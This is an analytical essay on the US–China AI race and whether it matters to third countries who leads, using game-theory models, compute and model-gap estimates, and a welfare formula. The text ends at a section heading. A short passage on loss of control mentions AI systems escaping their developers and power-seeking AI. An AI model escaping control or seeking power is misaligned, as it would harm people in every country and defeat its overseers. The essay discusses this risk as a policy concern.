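# The US–China AI race and the rest of the world: does it matter to other countries who leads?

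## Who is racing, who is outside, and what does it mean to lead?

In the AI race, the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems and to gain the wealth and military strength that may come with them. Companies do most of the competing, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Both governments back their own firms, and the US government also tries to slow China down, chiefly by restricting sales of computer chips. Third countries, meaning all others, including allies of either side, build almost none of the most capable systems. People disagree about whether these countries have reason to care who wins. One view is that it matters little to them unless they get cheap access to the leader's systems or the leader uses those systems against them.

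### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Models lose this status quickly, and a frontier model from early 2025 would be unremarkable now.

Most American developers keep their best models closed. They run the models on machines they control and charge customers to send requests, so they can raise the price or refuse a customer. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the parameters, the long lists of numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model. Users can then use it however they like, including for cyberattacks, as Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, compared using a closed model to eating at a restaurant and using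 an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison slightly overstates what open-weight developers share. Many keep their training data private, so users get a working model without a full account of how to make one.

Compute is the stock of specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a model takes a lot of compute at once, and running it takes more with each additional user. Analysts usually measure compute in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that the American firm Nvidia launched in 2022. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it.

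American chip export controls require a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Washington has loosened them in one respect. Since January 2026, it has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, provided that the exporter shows American buyers will not go short and that the chips pass independent testing in the United States, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers also brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000.

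### Four senses of leading

Discussions of who is "winning" often conflate several contests. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complained that Americans confuse the capability of the best models with China's electricity supply, pool of engineers, popular open-weight models and robot-filled factories, and so conclude that China is catching up regardless of test results. For a third country, it helps to separate four questions: who has the best model, who has the most compute, who uses AI most widely across the economy, and who has the most users abroad.

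The United States leads in **building the best model**. According to an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, that the lag could reach nine months as export controls constrain Chinese labs.

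Estimates of the gap vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. A US government centre tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in spring 2026 and found it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two to three months. Stanford's annual AI Index said in April that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

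The Stanford figure looks like the outlier, probably because of how it was measured. Rogelberg (2026) noted that it rests on Arena scores, which rank models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Once both models answer everyday questions well, these votes are a poor measure of which can do harder work. The other estimates may be too low. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American labs often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead to account for this. "Some months behind" is therefore a fair summary, and the evidence probably doesn't support a more precise figure.

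China, however, leads in open-weight models, which a country can download and keep. American firms such as Meta, Google and Nvidia still publish them, but theirs lag the Chinese ones in coding and general ability, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months between January and May 2026. The strongest model that a ministry or company can run on its own machines is therefore usually Chinese.

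China's ability to stay close behind the United States also depends partly on learning from American models. One technique is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the American advantage in compute alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk, which relayed the estimate, acknowledged that there is little evidence for the second figure. If it is roughly right, stopping Chinese labs from learning from American models would in time also weaken the open-weight models that third countries use.

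The American lead is much larger in compute. According to figures Epoch AI published in October 2026, 72% of the AI compute that has come into use since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The rest of the world has about 18%.

In November 2026, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 18% of the power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less than half as much work per megawatt. Horinger is one of the largest data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 megawatts, while its *Colossus 2* gives about 1.1 million on 946 megawatts for the SpaceX site. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's power capacity from the cooling equipment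 visible in satellite images, and its chips from Huawei's sales. It then checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but is short of chips.

Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between two countries, and other measures give different ratios. The leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. Counting only the chips in China misses those that Chinese firms rent abroad, which the Institute for Progress estimates at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026. Even with those included, China is far behind the United States in compute, and the gap in chip production is wider still. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. In a study of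 Huawei's plans to 2030, Epoch AI found that the main reasons are a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need and, increasingly, the weaker performance of each chip.

Compute affects third countries differently than model quality does, because a country with the best model but few chips could not serve the whole world with it, even if it wanted to.

**The widest use across the economy.** The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known case that the lead that counts is in how widely a country uses the technology. The potential users of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, are the entire economy. Most of the gain comes over decades, as one industry after another learns to use it, and rather little comes from the profits of the industry that makes it. On this account, the country that grows more powerful is the one best at diffusion, the spread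 of the technology among everyone who could use it. Diffusion depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers and close links between universities and firms than on a few brilliant laboratories. Ding's examples come from earlier industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and became the leading economy. Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where more of the economy took up computers.

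Many observers think China has learned this lesson better than the United States. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He meant that they are keen to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and less interested than American labs in artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any mental task a person can. Some figures support this view. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and it received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. But patents measure invention rather than use, and robots are only one use of AI. In software, China seems to be behind. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month while ChatGPT has more than twice that number every week, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according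 to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. ChatGPT's users are spread around the world, so the user numbers are only a rough guide to use inside either country. Ding himself has judged China to be weaker at diffusion than at invention. At most, the figures support the claim that China is ahead in using AI in factories.

Ding's argument is also weak in assuming that AI will spread at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. If AI systems can speed up AI research, a lead in models may grow faster than other countries can make use of last year's version. Segal raised this possibility in *The AI Balance of Power* and thought that middle-ranking countries would then never catch up. If progress is slower, diffusion is the only kind of lead open to a country that builds no frontier models, and Segal reported that many governments are hoping to lead this way.

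**The most users abroad.** Which country leads depends on which users are counted. No Chinese rival matches ChatGPT's size among the general public, but Chinese models do far better among software developers. Asia Society found that four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models from many companies, were Chinese. Its rankings exclude people who use a company's own app or download a model and run it privately, so they cover only part of the market.

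Hardware is different. Huawei's rotating chairman said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand for its AI chips inside China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Five American companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. A firm in Jakarta or São Paulo that picks a Chinese model may well run it on American chips in an American company's data centre, and so depend on both countries.

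### The countries outside

Third countries could gain or lose different things from the race, and the obvious way to start grouping them is by their ties to the United States and China.

Allies of the United States have a defence treaty or a comparable security tie with it. They include Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia and, in practice, Taiwan. Most are rich, and a few control something that both the United States and China need, such as Taiwan's chip manufacturing.

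China has fewer close partners. Its only defence treaty is with North Korea, but it also works closely with Russia and Pakistan.

The non-aligned middle powers include India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They have markets, money or energy that the US and China both want, and they keep working relations with both. Some lean towards one in defence and the other in trade, so the group has no clear boundary.

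Many states in Africa and some in Asia and the Pacific are poor and have little leverage. They have few data centres, and their markets are so small that losing their business would barely reduce a company's revenue.

Scholars of international relations have never settled on a definition of "middle power". Some writers on AI use the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, because the narrower one leaves out countries whose rules matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in its sample. The paper includes any jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage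 over how companies deploy AI. Whether a country has a frontier developer is not always clear-cut. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train their own general-purpose models, but use too little compute to count as frontier developers. Here, "middle power" means a third country with real economic or technical weight but no developer to match the American or Chinese ones. Many American allies fit this definition, as do India and Brazil.

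The poorest states have had little say in the rules so far. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, a European human-rights body, helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. Schwab and colleagues found that five were Latin American, the other six were rich, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council's AI committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

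## Why do the United States and China race, and what does the race cost everyone else?

Governments race when each fears what the other would do with a lead. President Trump summed up the American reasoning in September 2026, when he rejected calls to slow AI development by saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*).

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the theory behind the slogan the dominance doctrine. People who hold it expect AI systems to take over AI research, which would make the leader improve faster than everyone else and widen its lead. They expect the leader to use that lead to develop weapons and missile defences that give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no other state could resist it. If they are right, being a few months behind at the wrong moment could be as bad as being years behind.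 Even a government that isn't sure of any of this may act on it if it worries that its rival believes it.

### Why neither side stops alone

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND think tank, models the race as a game between two countries. Each country either develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from managing risk. The first to develop AGI receives A, and the second receives B, which is smaller. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

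To see how this works, suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, the careful country's chance is one in four and the shared cost is 1. These numbers are only an illustration. The expected payoffs, with the American one first, are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| US races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice. So both race and get 5 each, although mutual restraint would give them 6 each. This prisoner's dilemma arises whenever the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating, multiplied by what winning is worth, exceeds the shared cost, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

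If the shared cost rises from 1 to 3, a country that races alone gets 5, less than the 6 it would get from mutual restraint. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races (3 rather than 1). With these numbers, it makes sense for a government to hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

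Several writers think the real race is a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay, uses a simpler game in which nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and a country that builds it alone either wins or loses control of it. Building alone is a bad bet once the chance of losing control passes a threshold. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both publicly given figures at least that high. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses if nobody builds. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly call the race a "trust dilemma". They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive enough to race for should expect the race to be extremely dangerous.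 Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, finds that adding catastrophic risks to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

I find the arithmetic in the threshold argument convincing, but the argument depends on what heads of government believe about the risk, and company chiefs' estimates are poor evidence of that.

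 Even if they are right about the game, both sides still race when neither trusts the other to stop.

That trust is hard to build because AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, which are visible. Tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Abraham and colleagues also studied a version of their game with many rounds, in which each country can punish the other for accelerating, though punishment works only if each side can detect cheating. Restraint is easier to sustain in this version if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the steady returns from ordinary progress then outweigh the one-off prize.

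The two governments have begun to talk, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement limits how each side uses AI but not how fast each develops it. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

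### How racing erodes safety

The RAND game treats the danger as a fixed loss. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each competing team, which could be a company or a country, choose how much danger to accept. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

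A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, a team that cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of its rival is worth s × e. But the team has a one-in-two chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(2e), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(2e), or zero if µ is at least 2e.

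With µ = 1 and the highest enmity, e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The chance falls to 33% at an enmity of 0.75 and to zero at 0.5. Adding a third team at the highest enmity raises it from 50% to 67%, so a middle power that enters the race hoping to make the world safer could instead make disaster more likely.

More surprisingly, the risk in the two-team case rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows both its own capability and its rival's, because teams cut the most corners when they know they are close together. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is far ahead can be more careful.

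American AI companies have made a similar argument. In September 2026 Amodei proposed pacing development so that safety work could keep up, while staying ahead of China. According to Mint's *America versus China*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the proposal, and Trump denounced it as a "sick conspiracy". In the model's terms, the companies wanted to use part of their lead for safety.

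### What an outsider would want

Armstrong and colleagues model only the racers. The extension below, which is not in their paper, adds a third country that loses 1 if there is a disaster and gains nothing if either racer succeeds.

The outsider's expected payoff is −(1 − s), the negative of the chance of disaster, which doesn't depend on who wins. When µ = 1 and e = 1, that payoff is −0.5. The racers also do badly, with an expected payoff of 0.25 each, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. But each racer would do worse by becoming careful alone, whereas the outsider has no reason to give up any safety to improve one side's chance of winning.

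So the outsider would want fewer racers and less enmity between them. Once the racers know each other's capabilities, it would also want the leader to be far ahead, whichever racer that was. When enmity (e) is 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance. In commerce, by contrast, customers are usually thought to do best when two suppliers are closely matched.

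An outsider that gains nothing from success would prefer that nobody build the AI. If it instead gains b when the AI works, perhaps through cheap access, it prefers the race to no AI when its expected gain, s × b, is greater than its expected loss, 1 − s. With s at 0.5, the benefit has to be larger than the loss from a disaster. Access can therefore change whether the outsider wants a race, but the outsider has reason to prefer one winner only if that power would share more or take more care.

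The preference for a wide gap is the least reliable of these results because the model leaves out war. A trailing power that sees its rival pulling ahead might turn to sabotage or attack.

### Three ideas of victory

How much the leading country shares depends partly on what it thinks it is racing for. The policy writer Anton Leicht described three competing ideas of victory within the US and Chinese governments in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

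If winning the race means gaining a military advantage, frontier AI is a weapon and every foreign user is a possible source of leaks. A partner might let chips through to the rival, or run a data centre that spies can break into. The leader would share its best systems only with a trusted circle, and everyone else would make do with older models. A country would get into that circle only if it could keep secrets and if cutting it off would hurt the leader, for example because it makes something the leader needs.

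If winning means economic success, AI is more like oil. The leader wants customers, so it sells widely, and other countries mainly need to be able to afford it. The leader still has power over its buyers, but it would tend to use that power by adjusting supply rather than cutting them off. Leicht thought this world might be the most stable of the three and might spread AI's benefits fairly evenly.

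The third idea is a contest for spheres of influence, in which the leader sells access on conditions, such as exclusive deals that shut out its rival, and asks for resources or manufacturing capacity in return. Leicht's American example is the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew it. Leicht's Chinese precedent is the Belt and Road programme of infrastructure and trade deals.

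The United States now seems to pursue different goals with different countries. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, defined winning in economic terms, as having the world run on American technology. Towards China, Washington acts more as if the goal were military. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Countries that host those data centres stand to lose the business.

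Leicht also considered a scenario in which the United States restricts access to its best models to protect its lead, while China, unable to close the gap, gives its own away to win users and friends. Other countries then choose between expensive access to frontier models and cheap access to weaker ones. China's popular open-weight models fit this scenario, although American companies still sell their models widely. Leicht noted that China is behind in both models and chips, so it cannot realistically restrict exports yet. Its current openness is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it were ahead.

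### Is China racing?

Some researchers think the idea of a race comes largely from the United States. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded that people and organisations tied to the United States created almost all of the narrative that China is racing to build superintelligence to gain lasting dominance.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how companies used the idea of a race with China. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later judged it a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill on AI safety testing warned that it would help China take the lead. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the arms-race framing can also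 win American firms the patronage of other governments, so third countries may be spending money because of it.

The case also rests on what China has done. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its March 2026 five-year plan mentions only exploring paths to general AI. Transformer also points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, as a state project to build AGI would need to do. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and add that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

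Chinese policy and spending offer some evidence that China is racing too. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. In April 2025 Xi called on the country to secure a competitive edge in AI, according to an official readout reported by the Bengali news site Bongshomoy. State-guided funds put about 17.6 trillion rupees, very roughly $180 billion, into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford estimates cited in Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?*. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese firms compete with one another, but the state can still direct them when it sees a vital interest, as Asia Society observed, and it has recently pushed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

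Zee News also reported a forecast that China's largest internet companies would spend only 15–20% as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as their American counterparts. That could mean that China isn't racing at full speed, or that it can't get the chips it would need to do so. There is strong evidence that China wants to lead the world in AI as an industry, but only weak evidence that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

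A one-sided race is not much comfort to third countries. In Abraham and colleagues' game, both players bear the shared loss even if only one accelerates. Talk of a race may also help create one. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

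### What outsiders pay whoever wins

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways an AI race could lead to war. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Two governments that can't measure each other's AI may both expect to win. And a government that thinks its rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead might strike first. They also give reasons for doubt, since officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another's data centres over apparently harmless research.

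Taiwan is the most obvious flashpoint, since China claims the island and the world's AI depends on its chip factories. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a spiral in which Washington tightens technology controls and Beijing responds by seeking leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Xi raised Taiwan again at the Shenzhen meeting and warned Washington to handle the issue properly to avoid serious upheaval, according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026). A war there would cut off chips to countries that had taken no side.

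A race that nobody wins could be dangerous too. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, argued that if AI gives neither side a decisive advantage, the result could resemble the Cold War, with a tense stand-off and proxy wars. Those wars would take place in third countries.

**Loss of control.** An AI system that escapes its developers' control could harm people in any country, whichever country built it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Other countries bear this risk without choosing the safety level, and Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how developers build and test AI. The United States and China do have a selfish reason to help each other, because neither wants the other to lose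 control. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share methods for controlling AI, much as the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Countries outside the race buy scarce AI chips from the same few suppliers as the United States and China. Leicht wrote in AI Frontiers in July 2025 that Nvidia still had no real competitor for the best chips, and he expected no major relief from the shortage during 2026. Countries with small orders and little money are likely to wait longest.

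Rivalry between the two governments is only part of the cause of the chip shortage. Companies would be buying chips for AI even if China and the United States were on good terms, because customers want the services and the companies are competing with one another. The race probably adds to demand by encouraging both governments to back faster data center construction, but it is unclear how much of the shortage this explains.

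## When would it make no difference to a third country who leads?

The harms of racing fall on outsiders whichever power is ahead, so they are no reason to prefer one leader to the other. The Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further and told CNN that it "does not matter" whether the United States or China wins the race. Huang has chips to sell in both countries, which is a reason to be wary of his remark. Sean Durns wrote the article to rebut Huang, arguing that AI would let China extend its surveillance and coercion far beyond Asia.

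Huang's version is too broad to test. The narrower indifference claim is that who leads matters to a third country only because it affects how much of AI's benefit the country can get and whether the leader uses AI against it.

### The claim as a formula

Let L stand for the leader, either the United States or China. A third country's welfare under that leader is

W(L) = s(L) × V − p(L) × D

V is the value of everything AI could do for the country, and s(L) is the share of that value it can reach when L leads. High prices, refusals to sell and a lack of people who can use the technology all reduce the share. The chance that L uses its AI against the country is p(L), and D is the damage if it does.

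Subtracting one leader's result from the other's gives

W(US) − W(China) = [s(US) − s(China)] × V − [p(US) − p(China)] × D

Who leads makes no difference to a third country if it would get equal access to AI from either power and has equal reason to fear both. The same is true if differences in access and risk cancel out, which could happen to a country that gets better access from the power it has more reason to fear.

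Hostile use here means that the leader's government, or someone acting on its orders, uses AI to attack, spy on or coerce the country. If the term covered everything a country might dislike, no evidence could count against the claim. Cutting off a customer lowers s but does not change p, so the same harm is not counted twice.

### Three invented countries

The numbers below are made up. In each case the full value of AI is 100 and the damage from hostile use is 300.

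| Country | Share it can reach (US leads / China leads) | Chance of hostile use (US leads / China leads) | Welfare (US leads / China leads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China threatens it | 80% / 60% | 2% / 15% | 74 / 15 |
| The US presses it | 70% / 60% | 10% / 2% | 40 / 54 |
| Poor, with no threat from either | 30% / 30% | 1% / 1% | 27 / 27 |

The country that China threatens is 59 points better off if the United States leads, 20 from better access and 39 from the lower chance of attack. The country under American pressure is better off if China leads, because the 10 extra points of access it would get from the United States don't make up for 24 points of expected harm. If the damage from hostile use were 125 instead of 300, it would make no difference to this second country who leads.

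Who leads makes no difference to the poor country, but access still matters a great deal. If both powers offered terms that let it reach 60% of AI's value instead of 30%, its welfare would rise from 27 to 57. A government in this position should work to get better terms and need not help either side win.

The table may overstate how much the leader's identity matters to the first country, because it ignores the risk from whichever power comes second. Suppose the chance of a Chinese attack using AI is 15% if China leads and 12% if it comes second, while the American risk stays at 2%. Who leads then changes the expected damage by only 9 points instead of 39. An American lead is worth much more to this country if it is large enough to weaken a Chinese attack and the US is willing to use it that way.

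### A large lead or a small one

For some countries, the size of the lead matters more than who holds it. Anton Leicht argued in AI Frontiers that a wide gap between the best models and those anyone can get gives the leader more leverage over middle powers, which must then either get its permission to use the best models or settle for the next-best open model. If the gap is narrow, withholding a model achieves little because others soon match it.

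Suppose the poor country can get 30% of AI's value when either power is far ahead, and 50% when the two are close and have to compete for its business. It gains nothing if a large Chinese lead replaces a large American one, but it gains 20 percentage points if a large lead becomes small, whichever power is ahead.

There is some evidence that the rivals want foreign customers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the main factor in who wins would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", though Microsoft profits from that view. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025), which quoted Smith, also described Washington and large American companies as trying to force other countries to choose between the two suppliers. Competition helps a country much less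 if it has to give up one supplier to get a good deal from the other.

A narrow lead leaves a country that fears China facing a stronger China, and in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, close competitors take more risks with safety. An outsider could therefore reasonably want a small gap for its access but a large one for its safety.

### Does technological leadership make a country rich?

The access part of the claim grew out of an older argument among economists. In *Competitiveness*, Krugman (1994) disputed the belief, held by many politicians in the early 1990s, that countries compete in world markets much as companies do and that falling behind in technology would make them poorer. He argued that Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers, whereas rich countries are one another's main customers and suppliers. When one becomes more productive, the others get larger markets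 and better or cheaper imports.

Krugman checked this against American data. If foreign rivals were making Americans poorer, American exports would buy fewer and fewer imports, and purchasing power would grow more slowly than output. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85% a year and purchasing power per hour by 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990, the figures were 0.73% and 0.65%. Slower productivity growth at home explained 91% of the slowdown in purchasing power, and Krugman found much the same pattern in Europe and Japan. He conceded that countries always compete for status and power, which matters more for AI than it did for cars because AI has military uses.

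ITIF (2011), a Washington think tank that favours industrial policy, replied to Krugman that a country that denies it is in a race will eventually find ten million manufacturing jobs gone and unemployment at 10%. But unemployment was that high largely because of the 2008 financial crisis, so the figure is weak evidence against Krugman's argument.

*The Venturesome Economy* (Bhidé, 2009), which draws on interviews with the heads of 106 American companies backed by venture capital, similarly argues that it hardly matters where breakthroughs start, because they cross borders easily. Sony, for example, was tiny when it licensed the transistor from Bell Labs for $50,000. Countries differ more in what Bhidé called venturesome consumption, the willingness and ability of firms and ordinary buyers to take a chance on new products and use them well. On this view, Norway is richer than Nigeria because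 it is better at using other people's inventions, not because it made more of its own.

Bhidé also asked what would have changed if Nokia, a Finnish company, rather than Apple had dominated the market for music players. Perhaps a hundred design jobs would have been in Finland instead of California, and different shareholders would have made money. Factories in Asia would still have built the players. Americans would have lost little, provided Nokia had also tried to win American buyers.

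Krugman and Bhidé were reassuring Americans who feared losing the lead. For a country that was never going to lead, the question is whether it matters which of two foreign countries does. Their arguments still apply if both would sell to it on similar terms. Bhidé's argument also implies that access alone may not be worth much. A country with few engineers and unreliable electricity will have a low s under either leader, so who leads matters less to it because it would gain little from either.

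In *Modeling the US-Europe Paradox (Very Wonkish)*, Krugman (2026) shows how a country can share the gains from an industry it doesn't have by buying that industry's products. In his model, the United States makes all the technology, and both it and Europe make everything else equally well, which keeps their wages equal. Suppose people spend 10% of their income on technology and productivity there grows by 10% a year. Technology is then a fifth of the American economy, so measured American output grows by 2% a year while Europe's doesn't grow at all. But the price of technology falls by about 10% a year for everyone, so real wages rise by 1% a year in both places.

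This works only if technology companies compete, as Krugman acknowledged in *Europe's Tech Lag*. Otherwise they can keep more of the gains as profit. Krugman thought many of the benefits would spread even under imperfect competition. The economist William Nordhaus supports that view with his estimate that innovators keep only a small share of the value they create.

The evidence from Europe is disputed. Krugman (2026), in *Europe Versus America*, cites figures showing that average household income, before adjusting for inflation, grew by 3.1% a year in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2021 and by 3.3% in the United States. Since European inflation was slightly lower, the gap in living standards didn't widen. Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano, in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, object that comparing purchasing power year by year is no use for measuring growth. In an example from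 Silicon Continent's *European stagnation is real*, America makes twice as much software at half the price, so the value of its output looks unchanged.

That objection is fair if the question is how fast American productivity has grown. But a foreign buyer benefits from the falling price itself. The household figures support Krugman on living standards, but they cover one rich country that is good at using technology, and they end before the AI boom. In *Tech and the Wealth of Nations* (2025), Krugman himself called it "a definite maybe" that Silicon Valley's benefits spread to other countries.

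In May 2026 Krugman made an important exception to the indifference claim, writing that Europe could no longer be sure of access to technologies that the other superpowers develop. AlterNet's *US allies facing dire threat MAGA isn’t telling you about* reported that he attributed this to China's rise and America's abandonment of rules it had largely created. Dubach (2026), in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, accepts most of Krugman's case on living standards but argues that it describes the average year, and that nobody decides whether to buy flood insurance by looking at an average year. The formula has the same weakness because it averages good and bad outcomes. A government that might not survive the bad outcome should give it more weight than its probability alone would.

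### Threat rather than power

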